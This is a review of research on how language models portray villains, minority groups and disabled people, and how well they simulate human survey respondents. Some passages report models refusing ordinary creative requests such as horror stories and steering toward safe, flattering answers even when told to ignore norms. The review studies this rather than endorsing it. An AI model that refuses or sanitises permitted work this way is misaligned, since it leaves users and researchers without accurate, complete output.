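Yi and colleagues attribute the decline in scores to safety training, but most of it occurred between the flawed and the selfish characters. If a ban on harmful content were the main cause, the largest fall should have been between the selfish characters and the villains. The pattern fits better with training that rewards helpfulness and consideration, which selfish characters lack even when they do no harm. Scarcity of examples does not explain the decline well either. Villains made up only 2.6 per cent of the characters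 in the collection Yi and colleagues used, but selfish characters were more common than heroes and still scored lower.

The models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression rather than simply making bad characters nice, so their villains could be openly hostile and still be unconvincing. They had particular difficulty with deceit and manipulation, perhaps because these conflict with training for honesty. The study is better evidence of the difficulty than of its cause, because it did not compare base and tuned versions of the same model, and its grader was itself a language model that may judge villains badly.

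### More than an assistant's manner

Li and colleagues tested whether an assistant's politeness is only a role that a user could replace by assigning a different one. They asked three models to answer as themselves, to answer as a given person, or to predict what that person would choose. The bias was largest when the models answered as themselves and smallest when they made predictions, but even the predictions were more benevolent than people's real answers.

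Giving a model a description of a person to imitate seems to do little to replace its assistant manner. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate individual users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell the imitations from real replies. Adding a description of the user made little difference, but adding ten of the user's earlier replies or relevant posts from their history made the imitations harder to detect.

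Base models produced the most convincing imitations, which again suggests that tuning moves models away from ordinary human writing. Even after Pagan and colleagues chose the best prompts, expressions of positive emotion still distinguished models' posts from people's on X and Bluesky. Toxicity scores were also among the most useful clues for telling them apart, but this doesn't show whether the models or the people were more toxic.

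Li and colleagues also asked models, after they had answered as a respondent, whether the answer truly reflected that person's background or the model's own preference, and let them revise it. Qwen3-32B mainly withdrew its most benevolent answers, especially on social desirability and harm aversion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash became less benevolent in all six categories but stayed above the human level in each. Adjusting the temperature barely changed the scores, and translating the questions into Chinese never reversed the bias. Only a correction applied directly to the answer probabilities brought the averages to the human level.

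## How models describe social groups

People tend to think that members of other groups resemble one another more than members of their own group do. Psychologists call this outgroup homogeneity, and they have found it for groups defined by gender, age, race, political views and university subject. Later research found that members of dominant groups see other groups as more uniform than their own, but members of lower-status groups often see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one, so both tend to see the dominant group as more varied.

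A language model belongs to no social group, so it has no outgroup, but it could learn the status pattern from human writing. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024), Lee, Montgomery and Lai tested whether ChatGPT had learned it. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo (the July 2023 version) for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats ranging from biographies to horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each of the 104 prompts, then measured the embedding similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt.

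Texts about each of the three minority groups were more alike than texts about White Americans. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men, but by only 0.04 standard deviations.

| Group | Extra similarity compared with White Americans (standard deviations) | Texts mainly about hardship | Extra similarity when told to avoid hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.33 | 42% | 0.15 |
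| Asian Americans | 0.31 | 26% | 0.16 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.18 | 19% | 0.30 |
| White Americans | – | 4% | – |

Even the largest gap is modest. If similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 59% of the time.

The model wrote about hardship far more often when the subject was not White, which explains only part of the extra similarity among those texts. Gaps in similarity remained when Lee and colleagues told the model not to mention hardship, when they asked only for stories about a chef cooking for a loved one, and when they compared only texts about hardship. Five topics accounted for 70 per cent of the texts about White Americans, a larger share than for any other group, so a wider range of topics does not explain why those texts were less alike. The difference must lie partly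 in wording or in how the texts treat a topic.

The experiment included no human texts, so it can't show whether people would have written more varied ones. Some of the gap could reflect real differences between groups. Lee and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Guinote, Judd and Brauer, who reported evidence that more powerful groups really are more variable.

### How much evidence 13 million pairs contain

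The 500 texts for each prompt form 124,750 pairs, and the 104 prompts together give 12,974,000. The statistical analysis treats each pair as a separate observation, so it gives a standard error (a measure of uncertainty due to chance) of only 0.00065 for the gaps between racial groups. But there were only 52,000 texts, and each was paired with the 499 others for its prompt. A single odd story lowers all 499 of its similarities, so they are not independent evidence.

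To see how much this matters, suppose that the similarity of texts i and j has four parts:

s(i, j) = μ + a(i) + a(j) + e(i, j)

Here μ is the average, a is higher for a more typical text, and e is specific to the pair. Averaging over all the pairs almost eliminates e, but there are only n values of a, so the variance of the average is still about 4 × var(a) / n. The analysis left a variance of 0.69 unexplained. If differences in typicality account for half of it, the standard error of a racial gap is about 0.010, roughly 16 times the reported figure.

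After this correction, even the smallest racial gap is about 17 standard errors from zero. The overall gap between women and men is about five standard errors from zero, down from 79. Some finer results are no longer statistically significant. In the main analysis, texts about African American women were more alike than texts about African American men, with a gap of 0.01 and a z-score of 10.8. With the corrected standard error, the z-score is below 1.

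The small number of formats also weakens the gender result. The analysis assumes that the gaps between groups are the same in every format. If the gender gap varied between formats with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error with 13 formats would be 0.028, and a gap of 0.037 could easily be due to the choice of formats.

The choice of encoder also affected the gender result more than the racial one. Texts about each minority group were more alike than texts about White Americans under all seven measures that Lee and colleagues tried. Under two of the encoders, however, texts about Asian and White women were less alike than texts about the men in those groups. Text length can distort similarity scores, but it is unlikely to explain the racial gaps because nearly all the texts were about 27 words long. The evidence of homogeneity bias in this model is therefore strong for race and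 weak for gender.

### Flattering words that tell one story

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced a way to find what the texts have in common, which similarity scores do not show. The method is based on the linguistic idea of markedness. People often mention a characteristic only when it differs from what they take to be the default. An American writer might describe someone as "a Black lawyer" but would rarely write "a White lawyer". Linguists call the group that needs no label unmarked and the others marked.

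The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being a person from a certain group and describe themselves. They collected 2,700 of these self-descriptions, or personas, covering 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. They then looked for words that were unusually common in the personas of a marked group, using a score of this form:

z = (ln odds in marked group − ln odds in unmarked group) / √(1/a + 1/b)

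The odds are the number of times a word appears divided by the number of other words. The word's counts in the two sets are a and b, each increased slightly according to how common the word is elsewhere, which keeps rare words from getting extreme scores. If each set has 10,000 words and "resilient" has adjusted counts of 32 and 7, its z-score is 3.65, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. A word with adjusted counts of 5 and 2 scores only 1.1 and does not qualify. For a group such as Black women, a word has to pass the threshold against both White personas and men's personas.

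The marked words were almost all neutral or pleasant, and none had a negative sentiment score. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average sentiment of the personas was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. But the pleasant words differed by group. The personas described Asian women as "petite" and "delicate", and Latina women as "vibrant", with "curves" and "rhythm". "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. The words that distinguished White personas were mostly plain physical details, such as blue eyes and freckles.

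Cheng and colleagues also compared the Black and White personas with descriptions that people had written for the same prompts in an earlier study. Using published lists of stereotypes, they found that the models' personas contained more stereotypical words than the human ones. The models used only the favourable words on the list of Black stereotypes, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. But the lists were a poor guide on their own, because GPT-3.5 also described White people as tall and athletic, and so used more words from the Black list in its White personas than in its Black ones.

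Marked words show how one group's texts differ from another's, but not how varied they are. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, measured both in five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, using 15 groups and 100 answers to each prompt. The self-descriptions the models wrote as nonbinary people contained the most marked words and varied the least, while those they wrote as men were among the most varied. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also tended to have more marked words and less variety than personas of other ethnic groups.

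| Persona | Marked words in GPT-4 (2023) | Marked words in five open models (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | strength, resilience, beautiful, crown | strength, resilience, ancestors, justice |
| Asian woman | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, silky | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, heritage |
| Middle Eastern woman | hijab, modest, colourful, flowing | faith, traditions, warmth, independent |
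| Latina or Hispanic woman | vibrant, curves, rhythm, indigenous | vibrant, proud, heritage, warm |

Although every prompt was in English, the models wrote up to 10.5 per cent of answers for Hispanic personas in another language, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for any other ethnic group. They also used clichés for White personas, such as yoga for women, and beer and computers for men. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, two of the largest, had the most marked words and the least variety, while OLMo 2 7B, the smallest, did best.

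These results extend the earlier finding to newer models. However, Lutz and colleagues rescaled their main comparison of groups separately for each model, so it shows which groups the models described most narrowly but not how large the differences were.

### Disability without doctors or money

A model asked to describe an imaginary person can invent a pleasant one, so it helps to compare its text with what real members of the group write. For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) collected about 1,250 posts by people with disabilities from six Reddit forums. They also had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write 1,080 social media posts as people with a disability, such as blindness, autism or depression.

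A sentiment tool rated between 96 and 99.7 per cent of each model's posts as positive and 53 per cent of the Reddit posts as negative. The models more often used words such as "journey", "grateful", "inclusion" and "victory", while the Reddit users wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money. A separate classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in nearly half of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even though a sixth of that model's prompts were instructions to write as a person with depression.

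The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. People often turn to a forum when something has gone wrong, and one of the six forums was for people with depression. The models had to introduce themselves on social media, which invites a cheerful tone. The sentiment tool also rates each post as a whole, so a post that describes misery and ends with hope can count as positive. But the models' posts did not mention money or medical care, and that omission would probably still look unusual in a comparison with a different mix of forums.

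Bombieri and colleagues also had the models write another 1,080 posts as "a person". These were almost all positive too, but they mentioned careers, festivals, dinners and sunsets more often than the disability posts did. The disability posts had fewer words associated with joy and more associated with sadness. The models therefore portrayed disabled people as much more cheerful than the Reddit users, but slightly sadder than a generic person. Part of this difference comes from the prompts, because one in six disability prompts asked the model to share experiences related to the disability.

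Many of the disability posts moved from challenge through growth to acceptance, a pattern largely absent from the posts by "a person". Disability activists call the wider genre "inspiration porn" because it presents disabled people mainly as a source of encouragement for others.

### Summaries of real lives

Models also reshape the detailed accounts that real people give of their lives, so invention can't be the whole explanation. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 154 Black and White Americans who had described their lives as chapters of a book. The transcripts averaged about 3,500 words. Three small open models (two Llama and one Qwen) summarised each interview and listed the person's core values.

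Resilience, family and personal growth were the most common values overall. To separate the models' assumptions from real differences between the interviewees, Subbiah and colleagues gave the models the same interviews again, with a sentence in the prompt stating the person's race and gender. Any change in the values then had to come from this label or from chance. With the label, all three models were less likely to attribute self-awareness or growth to Black men. One model attributed hard work to White men more often and to White women less often.

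The labels did not always lead models to describe minority interviewees as more resilient. One of the Llama models found perseverance less often when told that the interviewee was a Black woman. The summaries also made the tone of White men's stories significantly more positive than that of some other groups' stories, so caution about minorities does not fully explain the models' positive lean. Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the statistically significant shifts were small.

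Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and assessed the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's lives, at rates between 8 and 21 per cent depending on the model, and gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men's lives than women's. These figures are rough, because there were only eight interviews and the raters agreed only moderately, so the raters' comments are more informative. They noted that summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and that another summary did not mention that a woman had been molested as a child. One summary reported a Black interviewee's limited experience of good relations with white people as a "hatred for white people".

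These omissions are stronger evidence than the missing topics in the disability posts, because the painful events were in the text the models were summarising. A death in the family is an odd thing to leave out of a life story, even though any summary has to omit something.

### When the portrayal is not flattering

In some tests, models portray minorities less favourably. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 600 news headlines, half of them false. The models answered as 12 personas that differed only in race, gender and age, such as a 25-year-old Black man. They rated how each headline made the persona feel on six scales, such as happy to unhappy or calm to angry.

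Each model was tested on the headlines with and without a label stating whether they were true, which gave 96 comparisons between Black and White personas. The difference was statistically significant in 84 of them, and in 82 of those the models gave the Black personas more negative feelings. The gap also appeared on headlines unrelated to race. The models usually gave female and Asian personas more negative feelings as well.

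Assigning someone a gloomier reaction does not necessarily mean portraying them less favorably. A model might assign more anger to a Black man because it has learned the stereotype of the angry Black man, or because its training text included accounts of why Black Americans have more reason to distrust the news. AlDahoul and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The 82 comparisons also reused the same headlines, so they are not independent, and counting them shows the direction of the gap but not its size. The result does show that models do not always make minorities more cheerful. The models had to choose from three feelings and could not add an uplifting ending, which may make the association with hardship easier to see.

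Different models can also have opposite biases. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models short phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked who might have written each one. Mistral Small 4 attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more readily than feminine phrases to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse. Qwen3.6 never attributed a masculine phrase to a girl but attributed a quarter of the feminine ones to boys. Five of the ten models showed no significant difference.

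The models disagreed more when Bolzoni and Capraro asked whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), GPT-5.5 averaged 1.22 for torturing a woman and 5.44 for torturing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman but gave 7 for abusing a man and for torturing either. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. Gender bias in one company's model therefore doesn't reliably predict gender bias in another's, even though models from different companies often write similar stories and essays.

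### What models state and what they associate

Psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people state when asked, from implicit ones, which researchers infer from indirect tests. In a typical test, people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can. Researchers infer a strong association between a group and pleasant or unpleasant words if people sort faster when the two share a key. Explicit and implicit attitudes can differ because people can control what they say more easily than how fast they sort.

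Researchers can look for a similar difference in language models by directly testing the associations between words. Lee and colleagues cite Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who in 2017 found human-like biases in the vectors that represent single words. Bombieri and colleagues cite later studies in which older language models gave more negative or toxic scores to sentences containing words related to disability. None of those models had been trained to be assistants, so their associations came from ordinary text.

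Assistants make much kinder statements about social groups than people do, but can still rank the groups in a similar order. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models how society views seven groups. They used the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that describes stereotypes by how warm and how competent a group seems. People's average ratings ran from about 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and the models' from about 3 to 4. Yet GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 ranked the groups in much the same order as people did, with women the warmest and men the most competent.

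Gemini 1.5 Flash did not follow the human order. The question also asked about society's views, so a model that gave the human order may only have reported a fact about public opinion. The models' stories are harder to explain this way, because those prompts asked only for a story about a person and did not mention society. The models still often made discrimination the subject of the story. A nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and a village condemned a bisexual character as a threat to its morals.

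Models that write positively about a group can still show negative associations with it in practical tasks. In one study that Bombieri and colleagues cite, GPT-4 discriminated against disabled candidates when recommending people for a job. In another, models that filled in questionnaires as disabled people reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. The questionnaire answers may be partly accurate, since disabled people have lower incomes on average. The job recommendations are more worrying because the association affects how the model treats a particular person.

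These results may mean that training changed what models write when a question is openly about a group, but had less effect on associations that influence other tasks. Anyone who checks a model only by asking for its opinion of a group will miss these associations. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model is trying to conceal an attitude, and none of the results show that it is.

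### Three possible causes

Lee and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain less about some groups, so a model has fewer examples to draw on when it describes an invented member. They expected an even stronger effect for smaller groups, such as Middle Eastern Americans and nonbinary people, and the results of Lutz and colleagues a year later fit that prediction. But models also described Hispanic Americans, a large group, with little variety. Text about a group may also be plentiful but stereotyped. Researchers could test the effect of coverage directly by training two models that differ only in whether their training text covers the groups equally. Lee and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

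Markedness could produce the same effect even if every group had plenty of varied text. Suppose that 1,000 articles feature Asian American women, and 100 of them are about heritage. Writers mention the woman's ethnicity in 90 of those 100 articles, but in only 90 of the other 900, where it is irrelevant to the subject. Heritage is then the subject of half the articles that use the label, but of only a tenth of all the articles. A model trained on these articles will write about heritage far too often when a prompt includes the label.

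Labelling White people should have a similar effect, since writers seldom mention that someone is White unless race is the subject. Several of GPT-3.5's stories about "a White American man" were about a man who reflects on his privilege and learns to value diversity. Lee and colleagues argue that their comparison understates the bias because the label probably made the White texts narrower. The best evidence for markedness comes from Lutz and colleagues, who found fewer marked words when a surname rather than an explicit label indicated the group. A surname can still suggest a group, so using one reduces the effect of labelling without removing it.

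The third possible explanation is the caution about sensitive subjects that developers train into assistants. Cheng and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in a published rating guide, told raters to look for text that "denigrates a protected class". A flattering stereotype would pass that check. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, only about 50 of GPT-3.5's 52,000 texts were refusals, mostly of requests for horror stories, but in one it offered a story of "resilience and triumph" instead. The offer illustrates how caution might steer a model towards one kind of story.

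None of these explanations is sufficient alone. Thin or stereotyped text and markedness can explain why a model associates a group with hardship or heritage, but not why its stories are so cheerful. Caution can explain the cheerfulness, but not why a model describes a Black woman as resilient rather than funny or bored. Plausibly, the source text supplies the hardship, and later training turns it into a story about overcoming adversity by steering the model away from despair, anger and blame.

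If this account is right, a base model given the same labels should write about hardship as often as the finished assistant, but with fewer triumphs. These studies did not make that comparison, so the role of caution is still an inference. Thin training text is also a weaker explanation for the life-story summaries, because the models were given thousands of words about each person. They may still have interpreted some speakers less accurately. One model's summaries of interviews with Black men were significantly further in meaning from the originals than its summaries for any other group.

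### Whether a kind portrayal can do harm

A reader could reasonably ask who is harmed when a model describes Black women as strong or blind people as grateful, since many people would welcome such descriptions. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that some disabled people might like to be portrayed as models of resilience, while others would find it disrespectful.

Praise can still do harm by leaving out facts that readers need, even if it doesn't make them think badly of anyone. A charity that used the models' posts to learn what disabled people worry about would read about inclusion and personal growth, but very little about unpaid bills. A psychologist who relied on the summaries of life stories would not know that one woman had been abused as a child.

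Praise can also become an expectation. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health. They argue that constant praise for resilience makes the conditions that require it seem normal. That research concerns the ideal in society at large and does not show that reading a chatbot's stories causes these harms.

The evidence about variety is more direct. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which people who came to see a group as more varied showed less prejudice and discriminated less. If the reverse is also true, reading many similar portraits of a group could increase prejudice, even if every portrait is kind. These studies of model text did not measure its effect on readers, so the size of any such harm is unknown.

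Models can already write about people without insulting or flattering them, so developers do not have to choose between the two. If they did, they should choose flattery, because hostile text would be worse. GPT-4 described a White man whose skin goes red in the sun if he forgets his sunscreen, and an Asian woman whose eyes "hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry". It could have described the woman in similarly ordinary terms without insulting her. The words that most distinguished the disabled Reddit users from the models were not hostile either, and included "job", "school", "pain" and "doctor".

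## When models stand in for human respondents

Some researchers and companies put survey questions to a language model instead of to people, mainly to save money. The model answers as a series of simulated respondents, and researchers often call the results a silicon sample. Here the researchers choose to replace people, unlike in studies where participants paste in model answers. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 complete 60,360 interviews about immigration and ethics. They put the cost at $604 when they asked a few questions at a time and $302 when they asked them all at once.

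### From a real respondent to a simulated one

Researchers usually start with an existing survey and write one respondent's characteristics into a persona prompt. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), for example, Li, Li and Qiu told a model that it was a male, Hispanic, Roman Catholic US citizen with a graduate degree, answering a survey in 2020. Researchers then ask the model the survey question, with the same answer options, and draw one or more answers. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) drew 60 answers for each of 9,249 real people. Finally, researchers compare the simulated answers with the human ones.

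*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) calls random sampling essential when researchers draw answers. If a profile gives a 60 per cent chance of a favourable answer about immigration, always taking the most likely answer would give everyone with that profile a favourable one.

Starting from real respondents also corrects for the fact that some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others. The share of a population that gives an answer is

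P(answer) = Σ P(answer | profile) × P(profile)

The survey supplies each group's share of the population, so the model only has to estimate opinion within each group. Suppose that 30 per cent of young people and 60 per cent of old people support a policy, and the population is half young and half old, so true support is 45 per cent. A model that reproduced the opinions in text written 80 per cent by young people would put support at 36 per cent. Asking the model about each age group separately and weighting the answers equally gives 45 per cent, provided that the model describes each group correctly.

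### What GPT-3 reproduced

The original case for the method is strong within its limits. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, short first-person backstories taken from real survey respondents. They set four tests. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the person's background from them. The answers should fit the backstory in content and tone, and the relationships between attitudes, behaviour and background should match those in human data.

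In one experiment, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Other people, who weren't told who had written each list, thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They rated about 40 per cent of both as extreme. Writing as a liberal Democrat, GPT-3 described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. A base model could evidently produce the kind of hostility that is missing from many assistants' answers. Readers guessed the writer's politics correctly for 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's lists and 60.1 per cent of people's, both well above the 33 per cent expected by chance.

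Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 predict how respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, had voted for president.

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Votes that matched | Votes that matched, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

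The 2020 result is impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstories included each person's party and ideology, which make most American votes easy to guess. Among independents, the predictions were not much better than chance, though Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group hard to predict. To compare individual votes, the researchers counted any probability above 50 per cent as a Republican vote, so a persona with a 60 per cent chance of voting Republican counted the same as one with a 99 per cent chance. The matches therefore can't show whether similar personas varied as much as similar people do.

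In the hardest test, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The associations between answers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, differed in strength from those in the human data by only 0.026 on average, although positive and negative differences may partly cancel out in that average. Argyle and colleagues recommended checking GPT-3 against human data on each topic, then using it to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for a human study. They did not claim that it could simulate a particular individual.

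### Misportraying a group and flattening it

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, asked for written answers and got much less encouraging results. They compared answers from 3,200 people in the United States with answers from Llama 2 Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models answered as members of 16 groups: Black, White and Asian people; women, men and nonbinary people; Black and White women and men; three generations; and people with ADHD, impaired vision or no disability. The nine questions covered four reasons a researcher might put an identity in a prompt.

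| Reason for naming an identity | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only members can answer from experience | 1 | What it is like to be a woman in America |
| Identity often influences opinion | 2 | Thoughts on immigration |
| The judgement is subjective | 3 | Whether a message is offensive |
| The researcher wants a wide range of ideas | 3 | Chatbots in therapy |

For each kind of identity, the researchers chose political questions on the two topics, out of seven, for which a large national survey showed the strongest link between identity and opinion.

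They collected 100 answers per question from each group and each model, and measured diversity in four ways: the share of words and two-word phrases that few other answers used, the average cosine distance between embeddings, the embeddings' total variance, and the number of options used when each answer was placed on a five-point scale. The two embedding measures are closely related, and they are equal when the vectors have length 1.

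On nearly every measure, all four models' answers were less varied than people's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five options in 100 answers. An option with a 3 per cent chance of appearing in each answer would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100, so the unused options must have been very unlikely. But the count may exaggerate the difference, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 classified all the models' answers, and a hundred people probably use a scale less consistently than one classifier does. The measures based on the text itself avoid this problem and still show less variety in the models' answers.

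Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call this loss of variety flattening. They distinguish it from misportrayal, in which a model's answers are closer to what outsiders imagine a group's members would say than to what the members do say. A model could have either problem alone, for example by repeating one typical member's view (flattening) or by producing a wide range of outsiders' guesses (misportrayal).

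To test for misportrayal, they also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. On the question about life in America, the models' answers as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to those of White people in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers suggest this happens because people rarely state their own identity when they write, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. They found no such effect on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

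The researchers argue that the same error harms some groups more than others. White personas were among the most misportrayed, but the researchers worry more about disabled and nonbinary people, because others have often spoken for them. For instance, relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma. They also consider flattening worse for groups long portrayed as all the same, since it conceals differences within them, such as those between Black and White women. This argument rests on history, and the experiment did not measure harm. For a pollster who only wants accurate numbers, an error about White men matters as much as an equally large error about any other group of that size.

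### The right majority without the minority

Li, Li and Qiu tested whether models reproduce disagreement within groups. They divided about 6,500 respondents to the 2020 election study into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. They prompted GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer as a member of each group, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They counted a group as nearly unanimous if fewer than 5 per cent of its answers differed from the most common one.

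| Source | Groups nearly unanimous on abortion | On unauthorised immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | close to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | lower than the others |

The human figures are probably too high because people in small groups can all agree by chance. The groups averaged only 16 people, and in a group of 20 or fewer, a single dissenter breaks the near-unanimity. A group of one is always unanimous, and three people drawn from a population split 60/40 will all agree 28 per cent of the time. The models' probabilities do not have this problem, so the real gap is probably wider than the table shows, and the apparent match between the 70B model and people on abortion is misleading.

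A model can match a group's majority opinion and still miss most of the disagreement within the group. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would let unauthorised immigrants stay and 40 per cent would not, but a model answering as members of the group says 95 per cent of the time that the immigrants should stay. Two randomly chosen members of the group would disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but two simulated respondents would disagree only 9.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05).

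A common measure of accuracy makes the narrower model look better. If 60 per cent of a group choose one of two answers and the model chooses it 95 per cent of the time, an answer drawn from each will match 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59 per cent of the time. A perfect copy of the group would match only 52 per cent of the time. Similarly, in the study, all four models had an accuracy of 0.55 on immigration after weighting by population, while the real distribution of answers scored 0.45 against itself. About 55 per cent of respondents had chosen one option, a path to citizenship with conditions, so a model could get this score by choosing that option for everyone.

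Li, Li and Qiu prove that always giving the most common answer maximises the chance of matching a respondent's answer, and suggest that training for accuracy therefore makes models' answers more uniform. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson similarly blame training that favours the most likely text. Neither explanation fits training on text prediction, where a model does best by matching how often each answer actually occurs. The proof applies better to later training that rewards a model for giving the preferred answer.

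The simulated answers also depended on how much detail the prompt included about each person. When Li, Li and Qiu specified sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly answered that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion, as half of the real respondents did. When they added religion, both models mostly answered that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which 23 per cent of respondents had chosen. In a real survey, the subgroups' answers always add up to those of the whole sample. With the simulated answers, a researcher could have reported either majority, depending on how detailed the personas were.

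### When the model also invents the person

Detailed survey data on real people are expensive and often private, so some researchers let a model fill in the missing details. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that doing so moved the results further from reality. The study started with people's age, sex, race and state from census data. In other versions, a model added facts such as income by choosing from fixed lists, added subjective details such as politics and hobbies, or wrote a free description of the person. Six open models produced about a million personas, which then voted in simulated presidential elections.

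The more of each persona the model wrote, the more Democratic the simulated election results became. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas' free-form descriptions and cast their votes for 2024, the Democrats won every state. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted toward the Democrats, although the models' training data presumably included the real results. Personas with more model-written detail also preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one that was worse for the environment, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*, but there were no human answers to compare with these choices. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead.

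The descriptions also became more positive as the models wrote more. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely absent. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that this optimism skewed the votes. At least part of the drift has a simpler explanation, which is that the model made up a political affiliation for some of the personas. GPT-3's predictions were based on the party each respondent had reported.

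Product designers also invent people, called user personas, to keep their future users in mind. For *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) collected ten personas from GPT-4o and one from each of ten researchers. GPT-4o's personas were aged 27 to 50 and all had office jobs in technology or business. The researchers' personas were aged 10 to 72 and included a firefighter, a gardener and an unemployed person. Two coders judged all ten of GPT-4o's personas stereotypical. Ten is a very small sample, and the word "user" may have suggested the software industry. The researchers' personas were not representative either, since seven of the ten were men.

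### Experiments about race and morality

A simulated experiment depends less on the exact distribution of opinions, because it compares answers under two or more conditions. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 154 published experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. Of 417 main effects that were significant in the originals, 76 per cent were again significant and in the same direction. The rate fell to 47 per cent for the 83 interactions, where the size of an effect depends on something else, as when a message persuades the young but not the old. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) reports the same 76 per cent for main effects in media research, but 27 per cent (six of 22) for interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so the models may not be the only reason for the lower rates.

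GPT-4 was less likely to replicate human results on sensitive subjects. Cui and colleagues estimate that the odds of replication were about 76 per cent lower for studies involving race or ethnicity and 46 per cent lower for those involving ethics. Studies involving gender did not differ significantly. The published version covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites that version as showing that the replication rate of main effects fell from 77 to 42 per cent on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

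According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. The team attributes this to the developers' safeguards. That is plausible, since models play unkind people badly, but the original findings on these topics may also have been less reliable. Repeating the experiments with new human participants would help distinguish between the two explanations.

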